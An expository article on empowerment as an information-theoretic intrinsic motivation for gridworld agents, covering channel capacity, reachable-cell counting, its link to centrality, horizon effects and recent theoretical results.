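# How empowerment-seeking agents navigate mazes, avoid traps and push boxes in gridworlds

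## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated on a grid?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much influence an agent has over its own later observations. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, or a simulated creature that moves from square to square on a board. Empowerment is measured in bits. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it later observes has zero bits. If it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes and tell them apart, it has one bit, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another. Researchers mostly use empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, meaning a substitute for the goals and rewards that programmers normally supply. The agent has no assigned task and prefers situations in which its empowerment is high.

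An earlier form of the idea comes from the board game Othello, where "mobility" is the number of moves open to a player in a given position. The discovery that good players should seek mobility was a breakthrough in the game's strategy. Other things being equal, the player with more moves is better off. Mobility is attractive because anyone can count moves without knowing how to win.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) extended this idea beyond games. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, and they have to write and adjust a new one for each system and task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single function that would work for any body in any surroundings, without a specified task. Their companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), gives the biological motive. Death provides only rare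 and drastic feedback, so evolution might have equipped animals with some general sense of which situations are good to be in. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all provide more options, though they seem unrelated.

Counting available moves doesn't work as a general measure, though, because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, different actions can lead to the same result, and the same action can lead to different results. A creature with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same observation controls nothing. The measure should reflect how many different outcomes the actions can reliably produce, and information theory already had a quantity for that.

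### Actions as messages

A gridworld is a simulated board of square cells on which time advances in steps. Its state is the complete configuration of the board at one moment. In an empty world the state is just the agent's cell, but in a world with a box it also includes the box's cell. The agent takes one action at each step. The agents of 2005 had five possible actions: moving to any of the four adjacent cells, or doing nothing. An agent that tries to move into a wall stays where it is.

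Klyubin and colleagues treat this setup as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent's actions are the signal sent, the world is the channel, and the agent's later observation is the signal received. Measuring how much information gets through requires three definitions from Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

Entropy is uncertainty about a variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Four equally likely values make 2 bits of it, and a value that is certain makes none. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the output that disappears once one knows the input:

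$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

It depends on the line, which is the table of probabilities $p(y|x)$ linking inputs to outputs, and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case. It is the maximum of the mutual information over every possible way of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A cell with walls on three sides shows why the definition takes a maximum over action probabilities. In a single step, four of the five actions (three moves into walls, and doing nothing) leave the agent in place, and the fifth takes it out. If the agent picks among the five uniformly at random, it stays put four times in five, and the mutual information between its action and its next position is 0.72 bits. If it takes the exit half the time, the mutual information rises to its maximum of 1 bit. The capacity is therefore 1 bit,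 as expected when the agent can end up in either of two positions.

n-step empowerment extends this from one action to a sequence of n. Write $A^n$ for the sequence $(A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$ and $S_{t+n}$ for what the agent observes after the last action. The empowerment of a starting state $s$ is then

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

The number n is the horizon, and the experimenter sets it. Only the final observation enters the formula; the cells the agent crosses on the way have no effect on the value. The quantity belongs to the state, together with the world's dynamics and the actions available, and has nothing to do with the agent's habits, a point that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes in a technical note. It follows, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) observes, that an agent can raise its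 empowerment only by going to a more empowered state. (Evolution has another way, which is to change the body. The companion paper of 2005 is mostly about that.)

When moves are unreliable, the maximisation requires a numerical method. The standard one is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. *Empowerment*, an introductory survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), sets out its steps. The algorithm starts by giving all action sequences equal probability. For each sequence, it computes how far the outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current probabilities. It multiplies the sequence's probability by the exponential of that difference, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Sequences with distinctive outcomes therefore become more probable. The average of the differences, weighted by the sequences' probabilities, is the running estimate of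 empowerment, and the algorithm stops when this estimate hardly changes between rounds.

Noise lowers empowerment even when the agent can still reach all the same places. Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and each sends it the wrong way one time in ten. It can still end up in two places, but its empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because its final position no longer reliably indicates which action it took.

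The main practical limit is the amount of computation required. With five actions, there are $5^n$ possible sequences of $n$ steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as the reason empowerment is limited to short scales of space and time. Some studies calculate empowerment over only one step. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), for example, runs Blahut-Arimoto on 1-step empowerment in its simplest agent.

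### Counting cells

Most of the classic gridworlds have no noise, and there the whole apparatus collapses into a count. The argument is short. In a deterministic world each action sequence leads to exactly one end state, so anyone who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about the outcome, and $H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$ is zero. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the end state. A variable with K possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 K$, which it reaches when all K are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that, by picking one sequence for each reachable end state and using the chosen sequences equally often. So

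$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of states the agent can be in after n steps from $s$. The 2013 survey derives the result, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, restate it with a proof of a few lines. It assumes that the agent observes the full state. If it does not, the count runs over the end states it can tell apart.

Choosing "one sequence for each end state" transmits more information than acting at random. On an open board, there are 25 two-step sequences and 13 cells where they can end. Five of the sequences bring the agent back to its starting cell (wait twice, or step out and back in one of four directions), while only one reaches each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. Random action therefore favours the middle and transmits 3.54 bits. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation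 for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by weighting each sequence by one over the number of sequences that share its endpoint. Every cell then becomes equally likely, and the figure rises to $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits.

The 13 comes from a general formula. On an infinite board without obstacles, n steps take the agent to any cell whose horizontal and vertical distances add up to n or less. There is one cell at distance 0, and there are $4k$ cells at each distance k after that, so the total is

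$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

| Horizon n | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

A "do nothing" action lets an agent arrive early and wait. If an agent on an open board has to move at every step, after five steps it can only be on cells at an odd distance from the start, which reduces the number of reachable cells from 61 to 36. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, use four moves and no waiting in one of their illustrations and get 2 bits for a single step, compared with 2.32 in the table. Empowerment values from different papers are comparable only if the action sets match.

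The logarithm also compresses differences in the number of reachable cells. An increase of a tenth of a bit means about 7 per cent more cells, whatever the starting number, so places on a map whose values differ only in the second decimal differ by a handful of cells. Because the logarithm preserves order, ranking deterministic states by empowerment is the same as ranking them by how many states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic version is basically a measure of mobility or reachability. It is close to the Othello measure, except that it counts the places reachable in n steps instead of the moves available immediately.

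On the open board, every cell has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. The values differ only when something breaks the uniformity, such as an object or the walls of the 10 by 10 maze in the first paper.

### What the agent can observe

Two agents that can change the world in the same ways can still differ in empowerment if their sensors differ. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding one pushable box to the open grid and calculating 5-step empowerment twice. When the agent's sensor reported only its own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as without the box. When the sensor also reported the box's position, empowerment rose near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits. Both agents could bring about the same arrangements, but only the second could distinguish arrangements that differed only in the box's position.

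Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows where it starts. According to the 2014 block-world paper, an agent with four moves on an infinite grid has 2 bits of empowerment if it is told its coordinates. If it has no idea where it is, it has zero bits, because the reading it will get after a step up is as unpredictable as the reading after a step down.

Besides n, the experimenter must also choose which observations count. The 2014 agents could pick up and place blocks, but their designers compared end states only by the agent's location, so moving blocks mattered only if it changed where the agent could go. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, made a similar choice for Crafter, a survival game with crafting, enemies and hunger. They counted control over the agent's inventory but not its health, since an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to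 get hurt. This choice is sensible, but it relies on task knowledge, which the method is promoted as not needing.

### The measure and the decision rule

Empowerment describes what an agent could do from its current state, whether or not it does it. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The probabilities that achieve the maximum in the formula serve to measure the channel, not to prescribe the agent's behaviour. Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the capacity a state offers, from effective empowerment, the information that a particular way of behaving actually transmits. They illustrate this with a hiker who can stay on a summit, where many trails begin, or go down one of them.

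An agent's empowerment can include many more positions than the agent will actually use. One of the 2014 agents stood on a bed of earth blocks and could dig but not climb, so it could never have got out of a hole. It usually stayed on the surface, where it used only nine cells. Its estimated empowerment was higher than those nine cells alone would give, because the estimate also included the underground positions it could have reached by digging.

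Every experiment needs a decision rule to turn empowerment values into moves, because the measure itself does not specify an action. The simplest rule is greedy ascent, in which the agent computes the n-step empowerment of each state it could reach with its next action and takes the action that leads to the highest value. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes this as the greedy strategy for maximising empowerment. When moves are noisy, the agent compares the average empowerment of the states each action might lead to.

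A greedy agent with a horizon of 15 compares only the places one step away, and the horizon sets how far out to count from each of them. It does not search for the best place within 15 steps, although the 2008 paper calls the horizon the measure's "foresight". The block-world agents also compared places one step away, estimating each value from 1,000 randomly sampled 15-step sequences. One of them, cut off from most of its world by a stream of lava, picked up a block, set it over the stream and crossed. Salge and colleagues state that the agent did not plan to build a bridge, though it looks that way to an observer. They think that each step in the chain raised its empowerment a little by itself.

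Other rules plan ahead. An agent can maximise cumulative empowerment, which is the sum of the empowerment of every state it passes through, discounted so that later states count for less. Suppose three cells in a row have 16, 14 and 20 reachable states, so their empowerment is 4.0, 3.8 and 4.3 bits. The agent starts in the first cell, whose only exit is the second. Under greedy ascent it stays there forever, because it can choose to do nothing and the second cell has lower empowerment. A planner with a mild discount, using the same measure and horizon, moves to the third cell, because it loses 0.2 bits for one step and gains 0.3 bits at every step afterwards.

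An agent can choose its n actions open-loop, committing to the whole sequence in advance, or closed-loop, choosing each action after observing the current state. The formula above is open-loop, as is most work on grids. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, both approaches give the same count because observations along the way add no information. With noise, the results can differ. The 2013 survey reports an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment, but speculates that the difference would be small in most scenarios.

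An agent's empowerment measure and its behaviour can each be open-loop or closed-loop. The greedy block-world agent scored states using 15-step action sequences fixed in advance, but chose again after every real step, so its measure was open-loop and its behaviour closed-loop. Both 2026 papers by Ji and coauthors use a closed-loop measure, in which the inputs to the channel are whole reactive policies, or "skills". They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time whose typical length depends on a discount factor, so their values are not directly comparable with fixed-horizon values such as $\log_2 61$.

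## Why does an empowerment-seeking agent prefer central cells to dead ends?

The maze in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* is a 10 by 10 grid. Its walls run along the borders between cells, so the agent can stand on any of the 100 cells. The agent senses its own position, has the usual five actions and moves without noise, so its empowerment again depends only on how many cells it can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell at four horizons and drew a map for each horizon.

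| Horizon n | Lowest value (bits) | Highest value (bits) | Cells in reach, worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 and 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 and 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 and 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 and 85 |

The last column is 2 raised to the number of bits. Over one or two steps, an agent starting from the best cell can reach as many cells as it could from any cell on an open board. Over five steps it can reach 46 cells, against 61 on an open board. Over ten it can reach 85 of the maze's 100 cells, while an agent starting from the worst cell can reach fewer than a quarter of them.

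Dead ends score low because most of the moves available there run into walls. In a long corridor closed at one end, an agent with a horizon of n can reach n + 1 cells from the closed end, including the one it starts in. One cell further out, it can also move back, so it can reach n + 2. The count rises by one with each cell until the agent is n cells from the end, where it levels off at 2n + 1. For a horizon of 5, the count rises from 6 cells to 11, and empowerment rises from 2.58 bits to 3.46.

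Under greedy ascent, an agent in the corridor walks out of the dead end without being told what a dead end is, because each cell on the way has a higher value than the one before. If the corridor continues, the agent stops five cells from the dead end, because the next cell is no better. In the 2005 maze, even the worst cell reaches 11 cells in five steps, compared with 6 for the corridor's dead end, so every dead end there meets a branch or an opening within five moves.

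Klyubin and colleagues then compared each cell's empowerment with the average length of the shortest path from that cell to every other cell. Someone who may have to go anywhere in the maze at short notice would want to wait where this average is lowest. The map of average distances looks much like the empowerment maps for the longer horizons. In their plot, average distance runs from about 6 to about 16 steps, and 10-step empowerment tends to fall as distance increases, with a good deal of scatter. They call the two "roughly anti-correlated" and give no coefficient.

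They also point out that the maps of average distance and empowerment need not agree. In their thought experiment, adding a predator to the maze would leave the average distances the same but change empowerment. This assumes that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, so its empowerment is then zero.

The maze experiment only assigns an empowerment value to each cell. No agent moves through the maze, so the claim that an agent "prefers" central cells is a prediction that depends on the agent's decision rule.

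### The box world as a graph

In a maze, states are places, so "central" has an obvious meaning. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, asked whether empowerment and centrality still agree in a world where "central" has no obvious meaning. They took the infinite board with one pushable box and treated it as a graph. Each node is a complete arrangement, meaning the agent's cell plus the box's cell, and each link is an action that turns one arrangement into another. The distance from one arrangement to another is the number of actions it takes to get there. This distance can differ between the two directions, and two arrangements that look alike on the board can be many actions apart.

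As their measure of importance they chose closeness centrality, a standard quantity from the study of social networks. For a node $v$ in a graph of $g$ nodes it is

$$C(v) = \frac{g-1}{\sum_{j} d(v, v_j)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path. This is one divided by the average distance to all other nodes, so the 2005 comparison had in effect used closeness already, upside down.

An infinite board has no average distance, so they had to cut out a finite piece. They began with the box in the middle and the agent standing on top of it, a position the agent can never regain once it steps off. From there they followed every possible sequence of 30 actions and recorded each arrangement that came up, which produced a graph of 419,121 states. They calculated the closeness of every state with Pajek, a network analysis program. They then computed 3-step, 5-step and 7-step empowerment for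 each state in which the box was still in its original place and the agent was anywhere it could reach in 30 steps. They left out the closeness values for states with the box elsewhere, so every remaining state had both values.

Anthony and colleagues report a very strong correlation between empowerment and closeness but, like the 2005 paper, show it in a plot without giving a coefficient. Both measures are highest when the agent is near the box. Closeness in the plot ranges from about 0.04 to 0.06, which means average distances of roughly 25 down to 17 actions.

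The correlation disappears when the box is too far away for the agent to touch within n steps. The agent then has the same options as on an empty board, so empowerment is the same in all these states (4.64 bits for three steps, 5.93 for five and 6.82 for seven), while closeness still varies. A longer horizon moves this region of constant empowerment further from the box but does not remove it.

The way Anthony and colleagues built the graph must also account for some of the agreement near the box. They grew it outwards from the state with the agent on the box, which put that state in the middle, so closeness would fall with distance from it even if there were no box. They did check that the graph's size made little difference, since closeness in graphs grown for 20 and 25 steps was almost a linear function of closeness in the larger one. But all three graphs grew from the same state, so this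 check does not rule out an effect of where they started.

They treat closeness as a "sanity check" and expect that a purely local version of centrality would have correlated with empowerment about as well. That seems right, since n-step empowerment in a deterministic world is more or less a local version of centrality. They found a similar correlation, at suitable horizons, in a random network with a few highly connected hubs, but could not say which features a world needs for the correlation to appear.

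### When a local count matches a global average

The number of cells within five moves is related to the average distance to a hundred cells because that average can be calculated from counts of the cells within each distance. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall*, use such counts to estimate closeness in networks with billions of nodes, where finding every shortest path would take too long. They count the nodes within distance 1, within distance 2 and so on. The difference between two successive counts is the number of nodes at exactly the larger distance. Multiplying each distance by its number of nodes and adding the results gives the sum of all distances.

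In a maze where the agent may wait, the number of cells within distance t is the t-step count $|R_t(s)|$ whose logarithm is the empowerment. With N cells in total, the sum can be put as

$$\sum_{y} d(s,y) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \big(N - |R_t(s)|\big)$$

because a cell at distance 3, say, is still out of reach at t = 0, 1 and 2, and so gets counted three times. A corridor of seven cells shows it at work. From one end, the agent has 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and finally 7 cells in reach, and the missing cells add up to 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. From the middle it has 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the missing cells add up to 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. Dividing by the six other cells gives average distances of 3.5 and 2.

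So the empowerment values for all horizons together determine a cell's closeness exactly, and the value for one horizon supplies one term of the sum. That term is a good guide to closeness if the other terms rise and fall with it, as they often do. The agent reaches cells ten moves away by passing through cells five moves away, so a cell with a large five-step neighbourhood tends to have a large ten-step one when walls are about equally dense everywhere.

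*How the network properties of shareholders vary with investor type and country* (2018) derives a formula for random networks in which a node's average distance to the rest falls linearly with the logarithm of its number of neighbours. A node with k neighbours has k nodes at distance one, and each further step multiplies that number by a roughly constant factor, so doubling k reduces the number of steps needed to reach the whole network by a fixed amount. One-step empowerment is the logarithm of k + 1, so even the shortest possible horizon should predict closeness well on such a network.

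A maze cell has at most four neighbours, and the number of cells within t moves grows no faster than the square of t. With so few neighbours, one-step empowerment can take only a few values. It is 1 bit both for a dead end beside a busy crossing and for a dead end at the bottom of a long corridor. Within two steps, an agent can reach 5 cells from the first and only 3 from the second. Counting links in a network has the same limitation. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, describes a "lottery" among nodes with a single link, in which those whose one neighbour happens to be a hub have high closeness and the others may have very low closeness.

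A longer horizon helps, but for any fixed horizon one can build a world where the agent prefers a less central cell. Suppose a corridor of 30 cells opens into the middle of one side of a 3-by-3 room. From the centre of the room, an agent can reach 10 cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 3.32 bits. From the twelfth cell of the corridor, counting from the room, it can reach only 5 cells, or 2.32 bits. Yet the average distance to all other cells is 13.3 moves from the centre of the room and only 9.5 from that corridor cell. A greedy agent that starts in the room would stay there permanently, at one end of its world.

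In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues suspected that the correlation holds only in worlds with a roughly uniform structure, where no region follows its own rules. They listed as an open question which worlds make empowerment track a global property, and said that nobody had characterised these worlds even partially.

### Empowerment as the radius of what is reachable

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues answered a somewhat different question in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They proved that empowerment is exactly a kind of radius. The proof requires two definitions.

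The discounted state occupancy of a way of behaving is a list of probabilities, one for each state. Imagine that an agent follows some policy and that after each step, including before the first, a coin decides whether to stop the clock. The clock runs on with probability $\gamma$, the discount factor. The occupancy gives the probability of finding the agent in each state when the clock stops:

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

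The horizon averages about 20 steps with $\gamma$ = 0.95 and about 100 with $\gamma$ = 0.99. Each policy produces an occupancy, and the occupancies an agent can produce from a given starting state form a set $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$. This set has flat faces and corners, and it contains every mixture of any two of its occupancies.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

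$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects q when the truth is p. If they think four cells are equally likely but the agent is certain to be in a particular one of them, the divergence is 2 bits. It is zero only if q matches p. Swapping p and q can change the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

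With these two pieces, the theorem reads

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Suppose a forecaster knows where the agent starts but not what it intends to do, and must give a single probability distribution q for where it will end up. Each behaviour open to the agent produces its own distribution, called an occupancy, and some of these diverge from q more than others. The forecaster picks the q that makes the largest divergence as small as possible, much as a planner might place a fire station to minimise the longest journey to any house. This q is the centre of the set of reachable occupancies, and the largest divergence from it is the set's radius, which equals the agent's empowerment.

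An agent that starts in a dead end will be in or near it for a while whatever it does, so the forecast "somewhere near the dead end" never does very badly. If it starts at a crossing, any forecast of its position can be badly wrong, depending on which way it goes.

In a three-cell corridor, the middle cell has higher empowerment than either end. Suppose the clock continues with probability ½ at each step. For an agent that starts in the middle, the relevant behaviours are staying, going left and remaining there, and going right and remaining there. If it goes left, half the time the clock stops before it has moved, so its occupancy is ½ on the left cell and ½ on the middle one. The best forecast is 1/6 for the left cell, 2/3 for the middle and 1/6 for the right. Each behaviour is 0.585 bits away from this forecast, so the middle cell's empowerment is 0.585 bits. For an agent that starts at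 the left end, the best forecast is 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21 from left to right. Staying, moving to the middle and moving to the far end are each 0.392 bits away, so the empowerment there is 0.392 bits.

The three distances are equal because, as the theorem also states, every skill (a whole reactive policy) that the agent uses at the optimum lies at the same divergence from the centre. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had shown this for methods that learn skills from one fixed starting point. Mutual information is the average divergence between the skills' occupancies and their overall mean. If one skill is further from the mean than another, the agent transmits more information by using the further one more often and dropping the nearer one, until all the skills still in use are equally far from the mean. Eysenbach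 and colleagues concluded that the number of skills in use normally cannot exceed the number of states, which is three in the little corridor.

The proof by Ji and colleagues takes four steps. A skill affects the future only through its occupancy, so choosing a set of skills and how often to use each amounts to choosing a probability distribution over points in $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$. A classical theorem about channels, which Eysenbach and colleagues trace to Gallager and Ryabko, then equates the capacity with the radius. Next comes an identity that holds for any forecast q:

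$$\sum_z p(z)\,D(p_z\,\|\,q) = I(Z;S_+) + D(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p_z$ is the occupancy of skill z, $\bar p$ is the average over all skills, and $S_+$ is the state when the clock stops. When q is the best forecast, no term on the left can exceed the radius, so the left side cannot either. On the right, the mutual information equals the radius, so the last divergence must be zero. The best forecast is therefore the average occupancy of the skills, and every skill in use must be at the full radius from it. Each such skill must also be at a corner of the set, because if it were a mixture of two other occupancies, at least one would be farther from the best forecast than the radius allows.

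Suppose the world is deterministic, a fixed horizon of n steps replaces the random clock, and the agent has K possible end cells. The corners of the set are then K distributions, each with all its probability on one cell. The uniform forecast is $\log_2 K$ bits from every corner. Any other forecast gives some cell a probability below 1/K, so it is more than $\log_2 K$ bits from that cell's corner. The radius is therefore $\log_2 K$, which agrees with the older counting rule. The link between capacity and radius holds for every channel, including the one in the 2005 measure.

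The 2026 values still differ from those of the 2005 maps. In a maze without noise, the closed-loop part of the new definition has no effect. The whole difference comes from discounting, which counts the agent's position at every moment when the clock might stop, not only after exactly n steps. In the three-cell corridor, 2-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$ in every cell, because the agent can get from any cell to any other within two steps. The discounted version still gives the middle a different value from the ends, because an agent that reaches a cell sooner is more likely to be there when the clock stops.

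The theorem is presented as the missing formal link between empowerment and centrality, and in one sense it is. It holds with unreliable moves and in continuous spaces, where counting cells doesn't work. But it measures the size of a separate set of futures for each starting state, and the centre of that set is a probability distribution over states, not the state where the agent stands. Calling the state with the widest set of futures "central" is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one. The theorem does not show that the most empowered cell has the lowest average distance to the others, so the relationship that Anthony and colleagues plotted in 2008 remains a correlation. With heavy enough discounting, the room at the end of the long corridor scores higher than the corridor's middle on this measure too.

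Ji and colleagues also computed empowerment values for an open room of 5 by 5 cells. The set of occupancies can have as many corners as there are ways to assign an action to each state, in this case up to $5^{25}$, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is too many to list. Instead, they drew 500 random reward functions for each starting cell and solved for the occupancy that collects the most reward, which always lies at a corner. They then ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the corners they had found. The result is a lower bound on empowerment because some corners will be missing. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, the middle of the room had the highest value, and an agent they trained to collect as much cumulative empowerment as possible went there.

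### Doorways and wasted attempts

Like central cells, a doorway between two rooms can be important. It may have few neighbouring cells, but all traffic between the rooms passes through it. Network researchers call such places bottlenecks, and Ji and colleagues offer a lemma that is supposed to explain why empowerment identifies them.

Suppose the agent wants to be found in a particular state when the clock stops, and it may try again and again, each time from the same starting state. In one version it draws a skill at random for every attempt. In the other it commits to a single skill and repeats that. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average. According to the lemma, empowerment is the average saving from commitment, measured on a logarithmic scale:

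$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0) = \max\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 (\text{attempts with random skills}) - \log_2 (\text{attempts with one skill})\big]$$

The average runs over the skills and over the states in which they end up, and the maximum over all sets of skills.

In the three-cell corridor, an agent that starts in the middle and picks its skills at random ends up in the left cell one time in six, so it needs six attempts on average to get there. If it commits to going left, it needs two. That is a factor of three fewer, a gain of 1.58 bits. Half the time, though, time runs out before the agent has moved, and it ends up in the middle cell. Reaching that cell takes two attempts on average when the agent commits to going left, compared with one and a half when it picks at random, which is a loss of 0.42 bits. The mean of the gain and the loss is 0.585 bits, the same empowerment as before.

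At a doorway, the choice between left and right decides which room the agent will be in. Choosing at random leads to the wrong room about half the time, and committing to a direction avoids this. Deep inside a room, the first few moves commit the agent to much less. This intuition is good, but the lemma doesn't single out bottlenecks, because it is a rewriting of mutual information that holds in every state of every discrete world. The evidence that bottlenecks score highly comes from the paper's maps of small grids with a gap in the wall, where the gap has the highest values if the discount factor is large enough.

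The "hitting time" in the lemma is the number of attempts, each beginning back at the starting state, and doesn't directly measure how many steps the agent has to walk. The paper defines a variant closer to walking time, in which the agent draws each new skill wherever the last one left it. This variant equals the average reduction in "temporal distance" that comes from committing to the first skill. Temporal distance measures how long it takes to get from one state to another and, unlike hitting time, also makes sense in continuous spaces. The maps for the two versions look much alike.

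### A key moves the centre

In an empty room, the most empowered state is at the centre of the map. Ji and colleagues built another 5 by 5 gridworld to distinguish the two. Walls divide this one, and the agent needs a key to enter large parts of it. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and the key is at the top. Two extra actions let the agent pick up the key or put it back, but they work only on the key's square. The state consists of the agent's position and whether it has the key, so each open square of the hallway corresponds to two states.

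The agent received no reward for fetching the key or for opening anything. Its reward was empowerment, computed as in the open room but with $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 1,000 random reward functions per starting state. The agent trained for 200,000 rounds by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. After training, it walked up the hallway, took the key, turned round and settled on the centre square of the board.

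That square lies exactly halfway between the start and the key, so an agent that simply preferred the middle of the map would have stopped there on the way up. From the centre square, the agent can reach little more than the hallway until it has the key, which also lets it into the closed areas and widens the set of occupancies it can produce. The most central state in this world is therefore the middle of the room with the key in hand. The box world of 2008 is similar. No cell on its infinite board is more central than another, and a state is central there when the agent stands near something it can move.

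The agent seems to show foresight when it picks up the key, largely because of the experiment's settings. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and an agent could cross the board in eight if there were no obstacles, so the value of every state already includes what the key makes possible. The agent also learned to maximise cumulative empowerment, so its decisions take future states into account. Ji and colleagues report results in this world only for that discount factor and decision rule. With a short horizon, the key would not have influenced an agent at the bottom of the hallway.

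## How does the number of steps counted change what the agent prefers?

A corridor of nine cells shows how much the agent's preference depends on the horizon. The corridor has a wall at each end, and the agent can step left, step right or stay put. The table shows how many cells the agent can reach from one end and from the middle. It also shows how far a greedy agent walks from one end if it stops when neither neighbouring cell is better than its own.

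| Horizon n | Cells in reach from the end | Cells in reach from the middle | Cells tied for the highest value | Moves before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With a horizon of 1 step, the end cells of the corridor have 1 bit of empowerment and all the others have 1.58, so an agent that starts at one end goes only part of the way to the middle. With a horizon of 4, the end has 2.32 bits and the middle has 3.17, and the agent walks all the way to the middle. With a horizon of 8, every cell has 3.17 bits and the agent never leaves the end. Only the horizon differs between these cases, since the corridor, the agent's body and its decision rule stay the same.

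Horizons of 1 and 7 produce the same walk for opposite reasons. With a horizon of 1, the agent can reach only as many cells from the second cell as it could from a cell in an endless corridor. With a horizon of 7, it can already reach all nine cells from the second cell, so no other cell can be better. Anthony and colleagues call the short-horizon problem the "horizon effect", meaning that with a horizon of n, anything more than n steps away doesn't affect empowerment. The long-horizon problem is saturation, where empowerment is nearly the same in every state because the agent can reach nearly everything from anywhere.

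### When the horizon is too short

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues wrote that the "time horizon n captures the foresight of the empowerment measure". Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field. For example, an agent in the centre of a sealed 3 by 3 room can reach 5 cells in one step, the same as on an open board. In two steps it can reach 9 cells in the room, compared with 13 on the open board, and in ten steps still only 9, compared with 221.

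On an open board, empowerment grows slowly with the horizon, but Klyubin and colleagues add that it jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something the agent can manipulate. The jump can be very small when the horizon only just reaches the object. Suppose a pushable box stands diagonally next to the agent, which can sense the box's position. In one step the agent can't touch the box, so it has the same 5 options as on an empty board. In two steps it can enter the box's cell from either of two sides, pushing the box in one of two directions, so there are 14 possible end states instead of 13. In three steps there are 34 instead of 25, a gain of 0.44 bits.

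Under greedy ascent, the agent compares the n-step values of the neighbouring states, so its choices can depend on things n + 1 steps away. Klyubin and colleagues describe the time horizon of their pole-balancing agent this way, as 1 + 10 steps. If the box is more than n + 1 steps away, the agent will find it only by wandering or by using a longer horizon.

### When the horizon is too long

If the agent in the 100-cell maze of 2005 counted 100 steps, every cell would have an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. A cell reaches this ceiling when n, the number of steps counted, equals its distance to the farthest cell, so the best-placed cells get there first and tie with each other while the others still score lower. In the nine-cell corridor, the plateau of tied cells begins in the middle and spreads outwards from n = 5.

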